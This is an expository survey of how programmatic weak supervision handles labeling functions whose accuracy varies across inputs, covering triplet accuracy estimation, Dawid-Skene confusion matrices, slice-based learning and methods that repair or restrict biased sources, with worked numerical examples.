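# Input-dependent accuracy of labeling functions in programmatic weak supervision

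## How votes are combined when each source has one accuracy

Programmatic weak supervision is a way to produce training data for machine-learning classifiers without paying people to label every example. A user gathers many imperfect labelers, such as keyword rules, database lookups, existing models or crowd workers, and applies them to a large unlabeled dataset. A statistical model then combines their answers into one label per example. Because the true labels are unknown, the standard methods infer each labeler's accuracy from how often the labelers agree with one another. They infer a single accuracy per labeler for the whole dataset.

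Real labelers are rarely equally accurate on all inputs. For example, a rule that works on one kind of text can fail on another. Researchers have proposed several ways to model this variation, most of which start from the one-accuracy model and relax a single assumption.

### A small task: spam under YouTube videos

The introductory tutorial for Snorkel, a Python library for weak supervision, uses a deliberately small example in which YouTube comments are classified as spam or "ham" (ordinary remarks about the video). The training set contains unlabeled comments from four videos, and the test set contains hand-labeled comments from a fifth.

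The tutorial supplies ten labeling functions in place of labels. A labeling function, or source, is a program, rule or model that takes an input and either votes for a label or abstains. One of the ten votes "spam" if the comment contains "http". Another votes "ham" if the comment has fewer than five words, and two more vote "ham" based on the output of an off-the-shelf sentiment analyzer. Abstaining matters because a link is good evidence of spam, but the lack of one is little evidence for either label. A source's coverage is the share of inputs on which it votes. Here, coverage ranges from 3.5% for one of the sentiment rules to 36% for the other.

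Running the ten functions over the training set produces the vote matrix, a table with one row per comment and one column per function. The label model, a statistical model, turns each row into a probability that the comment is spam. These probabilities are the training labels for the end model, an ordinary classifier whose input is the text of the comment, not the votes. On the test comments, a majority vote of the ten functions was right 84.0% of the time, the label model 86.0%, and the end model, a logistic regression on words and short phrases, 94.4%. Part of the end model's gain over the label model comes from its ability to score any text, including comments on which every function abstains and the label model has no votes to use.

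The tutorial also contains an example of uneven accuracy. An early version of one rule voted "spam" on any comment containing "check", to catch phrases like "check out my channel". Among comments where "out" did not follow "check", most were spam but a good number were not; one read "I'm only checking the views". The rule is therefore less accurate on these comments than on those where "out" does follow, and a label model that gives it a single accuracy must use a number between the two. The tutorial fixes the problem by tightening the pattern, but a programmer can't do this when the source is a neural network whose weak spots nobody has located.

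Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced this workflow in *Data Programming*. In their simplest model, each source has fixed probabilities of voting and of being right when it votes, and the fitting procedure looks for the values that make the observed vote matrix most probable. They proved that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks with the amount of unlabeled data at the same rate as with labeled data. Dawid and Skene (1979) had used the same underlying idea much earlier, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate the error rates of individual observers from patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. Their algorithm alternates between guessing the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those guesses. Crowdsourcing researchers adopted the model, and *Crowdsourcing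 via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it as the field's workhorse.

### Recovering accuracy from agreement

It may seem odd that agreement between sources can reveal how accurate each one is. For binary labels the argument takes a few lines.

Write the true label y as +1 or −1, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the votes of three sources that never abstain. The product v₁y is +1 when source 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong. If source 1 is right with probability p₁, the average of that product is

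E[v₁y] = p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₁ − 1.

The accuracy parameter of source 1 is a₁ = E[v₁y], where v₁ is the source's vote and y is the true label. It runs from −1 for a source that is always wrong, through 0 for a coin flip, to 1 for a source that is always right. Nobody can compute a₁ directly, because y is hidden. But the product v₁v₂ is observable, and it is +1 when sources 1 and 2 agree and −1 when they disagree. Since y² = 1, v₁v₂ = (v₁y)(v₂y).

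Now comes the assumption that carries the argument. Suppose the errors are conditionally independent: once the true label is fixed, a mistake by source 1 makes a mistake by source 2 neither more nor less likely. Suppose too that each source errs equally often on both classes. Then the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂.

The same holds for the pairs 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, which gives three equations in three unknowns. Multiplying the two that contain a₁ and dividing by the one that does not leaves a₁² on its own, so

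a₁ = √( E[v₁v₂] · E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃] ), up to sign.

How often the sources agree doesn't determine the sign, because three sources that are always wrong agree as often as three that are always right. Determining the sign requires assuming that the sources are mostly better than chance.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, built a label model called FlyingSquid on this triplet method. Because the formula needs only averages, FlyingSquid estimated source accuracies about 170 times faster than the earlier iterative approach on tasks with a simple structure. They also compared end models trained on its labels with ones trained on majority-vote labels, using F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms. The end models trained on FlyingSquid's labels scored 49.6 against 19.3 for majority vote at finding married couples in news articles, 92.3 against 88.3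 at detecting YouTube spam, and 88.9 against 87.3 at classifying the sentiment of remarks about the weather, where 103 sources vote. The benefit of weighting sources by estimated accuracy therefore varies widely by task.

The formula predates FlyingSquid. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) derived it for three crowd workers, in terms of error rates, in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* and added confidence intervals.

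One weakness of this method is that it divides by the average agreement between sources 2 and 3. If both sources are near chance, that average is near zero, and small sampling errors in it become large errors in a₁. Fu and colleagues' error bound has the smallest accuracy parameter in the denominator, raised to the fifth power. With more than three sources, they compute a value from every possible triplet and take the mean or median. Using randomly chosen single triplets instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

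The other weakness is the assumption that sources are conditionally independent. If two sources tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and the formula overestimates their accuracy. This concern has grown now that sources are often language models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that models used as judges make correlated errors because of overlapping training data, similar architectures and shared prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining AI verifiers without any labels, still requires conditional independence for every set of three verifiers.

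### From accuracies to a label

Once the accuracies are in hand, Bayes' rule gives the label. Let π be the share of positive inputs. The evidence for a positive label is π times the probability that each source would vote as it did if the label were positive; the evidence for a negative label is the same thing with the label reversed. In logarithms the ratio of the two becomes a sum:

log-odds of y = +1: log[π/(1 − π)] + Σ vᵢ · log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

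This is a weighted vote in which each source's weight depends only on its accuracy. At p = 0.9 the weight is about 2.2 and at p = 0.6 about 0.4, so one source at 0.9 outvotes five sources at 0.6. A source at 0.5 has zero weight. Majority vote is the special case in which all the weights are equal. An abstention counts as vᵢ = 0 and drops out of the sum, which is correct as long as the source abstains equally often on both classes.

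The input appears nowhere in this sum. Two comments with the same pattern of votes get the same probability, whatever they say. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, write the assumption as

Pr(y | votes, x) = Pr(y | votes),

where x is the input. In words: given the votes, the input carries no further information about the label. They call this the most common assumption in weak supervision, and point out that under it a label model learns only one set of accuracies over the whole dataset.

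By Bayes' rule, the left-hand side depends on x through both Pr(y | x), the share of positives among inputs like x, and Pr(vᵢ | y, x), the way each source votes on inputs like x. Uniform accuracy concerns only the second term and means that each source is equally accurate on every input it votes on, apart from differences between the classes. The standard label model also requires the share of positives to be the same for all inputs. If 90% of the comments under one video were spam and 10% under another, the same votes should lead to different probabilities even if every source were uniformly accurate.

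Ratner and colleagues make the equation a formal condition of their theorem, but it cannot hold exactly in most applications. If the input added nothing to the votes, no classifier that reads only the input could beat a label model with the right accuracies. Yet the tutorial's end model beat its label model by more than eight points, and Fu and colleagues found that the end model beat the label model in four of their seven tasks because it picked up features that no source used. These results are good evidence against the condition as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the sources' accuracy varies with the input, since an end model can also beat the label model by covering inputs on which every source abstained.

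### Accuracy by class and accuracy by input

The phrase "apart from differences between the classes" matters because a model can give a source different error rates for different classes without making its accuracy depend on the input.

The triplet derivation used one accuracy per source for both classes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) calls this by its crowdsourcing name, the one-coin model, because a single biased coin describes each worker. Keyword rules badly violate this assumption. Each of the ten functions in the spam tutorial can vote for only one class, and two rules that can only vote "spam" always agree on comments where both vote, however inaccurate they are.

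Dawid and Skene's model does better. It gives each source a confusion matrix: a table with the probability of each answer for each true label. For a two-class problem that means two free numbers, the rate at which the source answers "positive" on true positives (its hit rate) and the rate at which it does so on true negatives (its false-alarm rate). The triplet idea carries over if covariances replace raw agreement. With votes coded 0 and 1, and d for a source's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, the covariance of two conditionally independent sources is

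Cov(v₁, v₂) = d₁ · d₂ · π(1 − π).

Three sources again give three such equations, but π is now an extra unknown, so determining it requires further information. According to Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, three informative annotators are enough, but one or two alone generally are not. Two are also enough if the inputs fall into two groups with different shares of positives, because six observed frequencies then determine six unknowns (four error rates and the two shares).

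That two-group result holds only because both groups have the same error rates. Hanada and Futami assume that, once the true label is fixed, an annotator's errors do not vary with a classifier's score for the input. If the error rates differed between the groups, there would be ten unknowns for the same six frequencies, so a method that drops uniform accuracy needs more equations from another source.

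A confusion matrix still treats all inputs of one class alike. Under the Dawid-Skene assumption, as described in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), an annotator's response depends on an item only through the item's label. For example, the matrix can show that a rule catches a third of all spam, but not that it catches spam in English and misses it in Portuguese.

Even this limited flexibility requires more data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared ways of pooling the ratings of five AI judges, including Dawid-Skene as a main baseline. On a scale with K points, Dawid-Skene's confusion matrix has K² cells per judge, or 25 on a five-point scale, while Ahn's own method needs only K parameters per judge. Ahn scored each method by its rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries. On 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene reached 0.555 and Ahn's method 0.556. On samples of 50 summaries,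 Dawid-Skene fell to 0.529, barely above the 0.526 for a plain average of the judges, while Ahn's method reached 0.550. A model that also lets the confusion matrix change from input to input has to estimate far more from the same votes.

### Two regions, one number

A small example shows how the one-accuracy model fails when accuracy varies. Positives and negatives are equally common, and the inputs fall into two equally large regions, A and B. Three sources vote on every input. Within each region, their errors are independent and each source is equally accurate on both classes. Sources 1 and 2 are excellent in A and poor in B, while source 3 is equally accurate in both.

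| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | True average | Triplet estimate from pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Source 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Source 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The accuracy parameters of sources 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 in region A, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in region B. The average of v₁v₂ is therefore 0.64 in A and 0.04 in B, or 0.34 over the pooled data. The average of v₁v₃ is 0.48 in A and 0.12 in B, or 0.30 pooled, and the average of v₂v₃ is the same. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.34 × 0.30 / 0.30) ≈ 0.583, an accuracy of 0.79. Source 3 has the highest average accuracy, but its estimate is the lowest of the three, with a₃ = √(0.30 × 0.30 / 0.34) ≈ 0.514, an accuracy of 0.76.

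These are exact averages, so the error does not come from sampling noise. It arises because sources 1 and 2 are both less accurate in the same region. Over the pooled data they are both wrong on 8.5% of inputs, compared with the 6.25% expected if their errors were independent. Their errors are independent within each region but correlated when the regions are pooled, and the triplet formula attributes the extra agreement to their accuracy.

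The pooled figures are only a few points off as estimates of average accuracy, but they can lead to the wrong label. For example, sources 1 and 2 might vote positive and source 3 negative on an input in region B. With the pooled accuracies, the odds of a positive label are (0.79/0.21)² × (0.24/0.76), or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. With the accuracies that hold in region B, the odds are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.2/0.8) = 0.5625, a probability of 0.36, so the label is more likely negative.

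The estimate of 0.82 contains two separate errors. Someone who knew every accuracy in both regions, but not which region the input came from, would put the probability at 0.63. The drop from 0.82 to 0.63 corrects for the sources' correlated errors, which a better model of the dependence between sources could also do. The further drop to 0.36 comes from looking at the input, so only input-dependent accuracy can provide it.

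Sources 1 and 2 agree with each other and disagree with source 3 on a fifth of region B. The pooled model's most probable label is wrong on 4.6% of region A and 25.6% of region B. With the right accuracies for region B, source 3 outweighs the other two combined, and following it alone would reduce the error there to 20%. Confusion matrices would not help, because each source in this example is equally accurate on both classes, so the two error rates in its matrix are the same.

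With the estimates in the table, the one-accuracy model exactly reproduces the frequency of every possible pattern of three votes, so no test of fit on these votes could reject it. A fourth source would allow a partial check, because source 1 would then belong to three triplets. If uniform accuracy and independence both held, all three triplets would give the same value for source 1's accuracy.

Joglekar and colleagues observed this mechanism in three sets of crowdsourced tasks, where workers agreed unanimously on some items and split almost evenly on others. All workers erred more on the hard items, so their errors were positively correlated, as in the pooled example. The paper's confidence intervals for each worker's overall error rate were still fairly reliable, and were conservative in two of the three datasets. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a pooled estimate can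 summarize a source tolerably well and still be a bad guide to its accuracy on a particular input.

In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) search for wrong reference answers in benchmarks that pair English questions with database queries. They turn the output of several language-model agents into labeling functions and combine the votes with a standard label model. They reason that an agent may do well on queries with subqueries but struggle with complex joins, so they train a further model on the label model's most confident outputs to predict each agent's reliability from features of the query. On 298 tasks with manually verified labels, the full system reached an F1 of 0.919, against 0.890 for a majority vote of four agents. The comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it does not isolate the contribution of query-dependent reliability.

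### One look at each input

If accuracy varies across inputs, it can in principle be estimated separately for each one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves a version of the three-source result that holds at each input x. If three judges err independently given x and its true label, and each is better than chance at x, then the means, covariances and third moment of their votes at x determine each judge's accuracy there.

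The theorem assumes those moments are known, but a dataset does not contain them. Each input occurs once, with one vote per source and no true label. On a single input, v₁v₂ and the other two pairwise products are each +1 or −1, so the triplet formula always returns an accuracy parameter of magnitude 1 for every source. Rerunning a keyword rule on the same comment adds no information because it returns the same vote.

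Every method therefore has to pool inputs and treat them as alike. A large pool mixes inputs on which the sources behave differently, which brings back the two-region problem, while a small pool has too few votes for a reliable estimate. In region B, for example, the agreement average of sources 1 and 2 is 0.04. The standard error of such an average over n inputs is about 1/√n, so with 100 inputs it is 0.10, more than twice the average. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 inputs, all from region B. The formula needs the most data where sources are weak, which is also where a local estimate is most wanted.

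A well-chosen pool doesn't guarantee independence either. In the two-region example, separating A from B removes all correlation between sources 1 and 2, but only because the example was constructed that way. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports dependence between AI judges of 0.41 to 0.70 even among items with the same true label and similar length, including a pair of judges built on the same underlying model. Evidently, some property other than length contributed to those judges failing together.

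The remaining step is to decide which inputs should share an estimate. An algorithm can group inputs by clustering their embeddings, which are vectors that a pretrained model assigns so that similar inputs lie close together. Alternatively, a neural network can learn source weights as a function of the input. A person who already suspects which inputs a source gets wrong can also define the groups by hand.

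## Slicing functions and slice-aware models

*Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave users a way to define slices in code. It defines a slice as a subset of the data that matters to an application and on which a model may do badly. A slicing function is a program that returns 1 for inputs it places in the slice and 0 for all others. The method adds some capacity to a neural network for each slice.

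Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect cyclists at night. The developer checks the errors and finds that the object detector does worse than average on night images and on images with cyclists. She writes two slicing functions. One classifies an image as night or day from the brightness of its pixels, and the other runs a pretrained bicycle detector. Both functions will make mistakes, and the bicycle detector may be too slow to run in a moving car. The method allows for both problems because it treats the functions' outputs as noisy and needs the functions only during training.

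Slicing functions look like labeling functions, and the Snorkel library offers both, but their outputs mean different things. A labeling function votes "cyclist" or "no cyclist". The brightness rule outputs "night", which doesn't indicate whether there is a cyclist. It identifies a slice of the data but contains no information about how accurate any source is on that slice. Slice-based Learning doesn't estimate that accuracy either. In its main experiments, the model trains on gold labels, which are taken as correct, so it has no sources to weigh. The method changes the end model but not the label model, which still assumes that each source is equally accurate on all inputs.

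### The parts of a slice-aware model

A slice-aware model starts with an ordinary neural network, the backbone, which turns an input x into a vector z. Chen and colleagues used the language model BERT for text and ResNet-18 for images.

For each slice i, a slice-indicator head maps z to a number qᵢ, the log-odds that the input belongs to the slice. Its training target is λᵢ, the output of the slicing function:

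ℓ_ind = Σ CE(qᵢ, λᵢ).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the target. Because the head predicts membership from z, the deployed car doesn't need to run the slow bicycle detector.

Each slice also has an expert representation rᵢ, a vector that a linear map computes from z. A single prediction head, shared by all the slices, turns each rᵢ into pᵢ, the log-odds that the image contains a cyclist. The loss for this step counts only the examples that the slicing function marks:

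ℓ_pred = Σ λᵢ CE(pᵢ, y),

where y is the label. Because every slice uses the same prediction head, whatever is special about night images has to go into the night slice's own vector. The model also has a base slice that contains every example, with its own q, r and p.

An attention step then decides how much each expert vector contributes. With Q for the list of all the qᵢ and P for the list of all the pᵢ, the weights are

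a = Softmax(Q + |P|).

Softmax exponentiates each sum and divides by the total of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a dark image gets q values of 2 for the night slice, −3 for the cyclist slice and 3 for the base slice, with corresponding p values of −2.5, 1 and 0.2. The sums are 4.5, −2 and 3.2, and the weights are about 0.78, 0.001 and 0.21. The night expert gets the most weight because its prediction that there is no cyclist is confident. It would get the same weight if that prediction were wrong, since |P| measures how far a prediction is from even odds, not how often such predictions are right.

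The weighted sum of the expert vectors, z′ = Σ aᵢrᵢ, goes to a final head h, which makes the prediction that the car would use. Its loss is ℓ_base = CE(h(z′), y), and the whole network trains on the sum of the three:

ℓ_train = ℓ_base + ℓ_ind + ℓ_pred.

Chen and colleagues use the name "slice-residual-attention modules" for the components between the backbone and the final head. "Residual" refers to the modules' purpose of capturing how predictions in a slice should differ from those for the data as a whole.

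An experiment on an artificial dataset with four slices tested whether attention needs both Q and |P|. Overall F1 was 77.1 with equal weights, 78.1 with Q alone, 79.3 with |P| alone and 82.7 with both. Using both gave the highest score on three of the slices, but on the fourth it scored 66.7, compared with 72.0 with equal weights.

### Tests on artificial data

In a separate artificial task, a straight line separates more than 95% of the points into two classes, and two small slices near the line follow a different rule. The table gives F1 scores. Data programming, the method of Ratner and colleagues, weights heuristics using only their outputs. A mixture of experts trains a complete network for each slice, so it needs about twice as many parameters here as the slice-aware model.

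| | Overall | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.56 | 52.94 | 68.75 |
| Data programming | 96.88 | 44.12 | 43.75 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.48 | 88.24 | 87.50 |
| Slice-aware model | 97.92 | 91.18 | 81.25 |

The overall scores barely differ, although the plain network is nearly useless on slice 1. Data programming does worse than the plain network on both slices. Chen and colleagues point out that their model has strictly more information than data programming, because it uses each point's features as well as the heuristics' outputs. The comparison therefore shows that features help, which is a weaker result than showing that one way of weighting heuristics beats another.

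The slice-aware model scores 38.2 percentage points higher than the plain network on slice 1 and 12.5 higher on slice 2. The average gain is therefore 25.4, though the paper's text gives it as 38.2. The slices also appear to be tiny. Every score for slice 1 is a multiple of 1/34 and every score for slice 2 is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests 34 and 16 test examples. If so, the gain on slice 2 amounts to two more examples classified correctly.

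Chen and colleagues also corrupted a slicing function and plotted the output of its indicator head. With 40% noise, the head gave low probabilities to the wrongly marked points and still recovered the slice. With 80% noise, it gave roughly the same probability everywhere, so the model effectively dropped the slice. They published no F1 scores with the plots, so how the noise affected the final predictions is unknown. The robustness probably depends on the kind of noise. An indicator head can ignore randomly scattered errors because it can't predict them from the features. But if the brightness rule marks every tunnel as night, the head will learn that error because tunnels have recognizable features.

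### Tests on gold labels

The real tasks were CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and detecting cyclists in video from a car. For the two language tasks, Chen and colleagues mostly took their slices from a published analysis of common errors. For example, they wrote slicing functions for sentences containing "where" and for sentence pairs with a negation. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five random seeds. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect predictions.

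| | Plain model | Slice-aware model | Overall gain | Average slice gain | Largest slice gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Matthews) | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| RTE (F1) | 67.0 ± 1.6 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Cyclist detection (F1) | 39.4 ± 5.4 | 40.9 ± 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

The overall gains on CoLA and cyclist detection are within the noise, since each is smaller than either model's standard deviation. The RTE gain is more convincing because it is three times the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.8 with five runs per model. But the RTE test set has only 275 sentence pairs, and variation across seeds may not capture the error from sampling so few. A simpler model with a separate output head for each slice and hand-tuned weights on the weak slices also reached 69.4, so the result doesn't show that attention is necessary. The paper's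 abstract claims gains of up to 4.6 F1 overall, which matches the average slice gain on RTE but none of the overall gains.

The slice gains are larger but are reported without standard deviations. Not every slice benefited. On CoLA, the model overfit sentences that end in an adverb, and on RTE, it lost just under a point on common negations.

The cyclist experiment also differs from its motivating example. Its slicing functions mark images that contain objects such as buses, benches and traffic lights, but none marks images taken at night. The validation and test frames come from alternating batches of five frames in a single clip, so they closely resemble each other.

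In *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested the method separately at Amazon. On CoLA, with two slices and a small network on top of BERT's output, it raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.71 on long sentences and from 0.65 to 0.72 on questions. Overall F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.69. These results support the claim that slice-aware models improve performance on slices without much loss elsewhere, but not the claim that they improve overall performance.

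Small slices make such a pattern likely. In another of their tasks, sorting requests to a voice assistant into 64 types, a slice of short requests had 122 of the 5,124 test examples. A seven-point gain on that slice raises overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

The attention formula also doesn't extend directly to the 64-way task. With two classes, each expert outputs a single number, so |P| has one entry per slice, like Q. With 64 classes, each expert outputs 64 numbers, and it is not obvious how to add them to one membership score. For this task, Wang and colleagues dropped the confidence term |P| and added another set of weights, which depend on how close the backbone's vector is to a learned prototype of each slice. Snorkel's open-source implementation of the original model supports only binary classification.

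### Training on data programming's labels

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues applied the method to weak supervision. They used two tasks that involve finding relations in text: married couples in news articles (Spouses) and chemicals that cause diseases in medical abstracts (CDR). Both tasks already had public labeling functions for data programming. They first ran data programming to obtain a probabilistic label for each example. Then they reused the labeling functions as slicing functions, keeping only whether each one fired and ignoring which class it voted for. They trained the slice-aware model on the probabilistic labels, without any gold labels.

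F1 rose from 41.9 to 42.8 on Spouses and from 56.4 to 57.7 on CDR. The largest gain on any slice was 15.9. The paper reports no standard deviations for these results, and the F1 gains of 0.9 and 1.3 are no larger than the plain model's variation across seeds on CoLA and RTE.

It is also hard to tell what caused the gains. Chen and colleagues again point to the features, which their model uses and data programming does not. But any end model uses them, and the one in the spam tutorial beat its label model without slices. The paper's description also leaves unclear whether 41.9 and 56.4 are the scores of the label model or of a plain network trained on the same labels. If they are the network's scores, the gains do measure the contribution of the slices. Otherwise, such a network would be the natural control, and the paper doesn't report one.

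Chen and colleagues write that their modules produce accurate estimates of the quality of supervision sources, and their evidence is the F1 of the final predictions. They did not compare any estimate with a labeling function's true accuracy on a slice, and a user would need that comparison to decide where to trust the function.

### When the labels in a slice are wrong

The network learns its task from two losses, ℓ_pred and ℓ_base, which compare its predictions with y. When y comes from a label model, the network minimizes these losses by predicting the average label that the label model gives to inputs with the same features. Training can correct the labels in a slice only if that average falls on the right side of 0.5.

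In region B of the earlier two-region example, the pooled label model is often wrong, but its errors are random within each class. Averaged over all vote patterns, a positive input in B gets a label of about 0.68 and a negative one about 0.32. An end model whose features separate the two classes in B could therefore classify every input there correctly, despite the faulty labels. It wouldn't need a slicing function for this, though one might help if B were small.

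Now suppose that all the sources tend to miss cyclists at night, so that 70% of the night images with a cyclist are labeled "no cyclist". The night expert trains only on night images, so it learns to predict "no cyclist" for the ones with a cyclist, and more data of the same kind reinforces this error. A plain network could do better by accident, because it might underfit the small slice and apply a rule it learned from daytime images. The slice-aware model corrected this kind of underfitting in the synthetic test, but the correction does harm when most of the labels in the slice are wrong.

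A related result comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong pretrained student model learns from a weaker teacher model's labels and sometimes surpasses the teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data with a minority group in which a usual cue fails, such as cows photographed away from pastures. If the minority is as common in the student's unlabeled data as in the teacher's training data, the student always surpasses the teacher, given enough of the teacher's labels. If the two shares differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

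Their theory assumes that the teacher's features are good enough for the task and that its errors come only from too little training data. A keyword rule that fails on an entire slice is worse than the teacher they assume. Liu and colleagues also propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This needs no group labels and brought consistent gains on image benchmarks across ten teacher-student pairs. It seems less promising for a slice with consistently wrong labels, since the student may be confident there too.

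The alternative is to repair the votes before the label model combines them. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) does this for sources that work well on one group of people and badly on another. In one of its examples, a bank's credit-score threshold may work for most applicants but fail for immigrants, who have had less time to build up credit. The paper assumes that each source j is most accurate at a point cⱼ in feature space, called its center. The parameter θⱼ/(1 + d(x, cⱼ)) sets the source's accuracy at input x, where d is the distance from the center. As the distance grows, the parameter approaches zero and the source approaches random guessing.

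Their method estimates each source's accuracy in each group by applying the triplet formula to the groups separately. If a source is clearly worse on one group, the method matches each input in that group with a similar one in the other group and copies the source's vote from the match. Before matching, it can make the groups comparable by using optimal transport to shift one group's distribution onto the other's with as little total movement as possible. The label model and the end model then run as usual.

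On census records (the Adult dataset), one source was between 90% and 100% accurate on one group and between 60% and 70% on the other. Copying votes from nearest neighbors to repair this problem had mixed results. On a bank-marketing dataset, it raised the end model's accuracy from 0.674 to 0.876 and its F1 from 0.258 to 0.550. On Adult, one variant of the method raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.723 and another lowered it to 0.560. On a dataset of online comments where about a tenth of the examples are positive, accuracy rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.882, but F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.070 or less.

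Shin and colleagues also tried the repair without predefined groups. They used Domino, an algorithm that searches an embedding space for regions where a model makes many errors. Domino normally needs true labels, but they used the label model's labels instead. On a dataset of mushrooms, F1 went from 0.866 to 0.790, 0.903 or 0.935, depending on the variant. The substitution limits what the search can find, because a region where the label model is confidently wrong will look like one where it is right. In the accuracy model, a source's accuracy can fall to chance but not below it, so the model doesn't describe the night images in which most of the labels are wrong.

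### Slicing functions in 2025 and 2026

Recent documentation from Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the Snorkel project, mostly describes slices as a tool for evaluation. *Using data slices*, which covers version 25.1 of its commercial platform, still described slicing functions that could assign data points to a slice automatically, but it stated that "slices cannot be directly used for model training". The *User Guide for Snorkel Flow 26.1* (2026) contains the same restriction. In that version, users create slices by hand or by saving a filter, and data scientists use them to track how a system built on language models performs on each subset, not to train a slice-aware network.

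Slicing functions have become cheaper to write. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to turn a criterion the user states in words into a slicing function. Marking one slice in a dataset of 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on how much a person helped with the prompt, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

Other researchers search for slices that nobody has thought of. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), an algorithm uses a labeled validation set to learn slicing functions for which a model's average loss inside the slice exceeds its average loss on all the data by a set margin. Such a function marks where accuracy is low, which is possible because the validation set has labels. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds error slices from concepts that people can interpret, and *CASPER* (2026) ranks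 slices to make regression testing (rerunning tests after a change) more efficient for systems built on language models.

With some gold labels, a user can measure accuracy on a slice even if the slicing function is unreliable. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to mark images by attributes such as a pedestrian's age or clothing color. CLIP makes mistakes, so they derived a correction. Let e₁ be the error rate on the marked inputs and e₀ the error rate on the rest. Let m₁ be the share of marked inputs that truly belong to the slice, and m₀ the share of unmarked inputs that truly lie outside it. Then

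true error rate in the slice = [e₁m₀ − e₀(1 − m₁)] / (m₁ + m₀ − 1).

The formula works for labeling functions as well as vision models. Suppose a source errs on 40% of night images and 10% of the others, and that m₁ is 0.8 and m₀ is 0.9. The source will appear to err on 34% of the images marked as night and 13% of the rest, which understates the difference. The formula gives (0.34 × 0.9 − 0.13 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.40, the true error rate on night images.

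The calculation needs gold labels to count the source's errors and a hand-checked sample to find m₁ and m₀. It also assumes that, among images inside the slice, the source errs equally often on those the slicing function flags and those it doesn't, and likewise among images outside the slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption did not always hold. For example, a dark and blurred image can be hard for both the slicing function and the source.

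## Limiting a rule to the inputs it was written for

People usually write labeling functions while looking at examples. Someone who reads a phone review with the phrase "highly recommend" may label it positive and then write a rule that does the same for every review containing the phrase. The rule labels that review correctly but mislabels one whose author would highly recommend the phone "if it weren't for their poor service". The standard pipeline keeps the rule and discards the review that prompted it, even though that review helps show which inputs the rule labels correctly.

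### A learned coverage variable

Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, based a training method on this clue. They call the original review an exemplar of the rule. They assume that a rule makes no errors close to its exemplars, and that its errors come from generalizing too far from them.

For each rule j and each input x on which it votes, the method defines a hidden coverage variable rⱼ. If rⱼ = 1, the rule applies to x and its label is correct. If rⱼ = 0, the rule does not apply to x, and the method treats its vote as an abstention. A neural network estimates P(rⱼ = 1 | x) from the embedding of x and the rule's index. A second network, the classifier, estimates P(y | x), and the method trains both networks together.

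Gold labels fix some of the coverage variables. The variable is 1 for a rule on its own exemplar and 0 wherever a gold label contradicts the rule's vote. Where a gold label agrees with the vote, the training loss pushes the variable towards 1 but tolerates exceptions. On unlabeled inputs the variable is unknown, and the two networks constrain each other through an implication: if rⱼ = 1, then y must be ℓⱼ, the label the rule votes for. The corresponding loss is

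−log[1 − P(rⱼ = 1 | x) · (1 − P(ℓⱼ | x))].

The product inside the brackets is the estimated probability that the rule applies but the label is something else. Suppose the coverage network gives 0.9 and the classifier gives the rule's label only 0.1. The product is then 0.81 and the loss is 1.66. The loss falls to 0.09 if either the coverage estimate drops to 0.1 or the classifier's probability rises to 0.9. Training can therefore reduce the loss by restricting the rule or by changing the classifier, and which one happens depends partly on what the networks have learned from gold labels and other rules. Setting every unknown coverage variable to 0 would also remove the loss, so the terms that push coverage towards 1 are essential.

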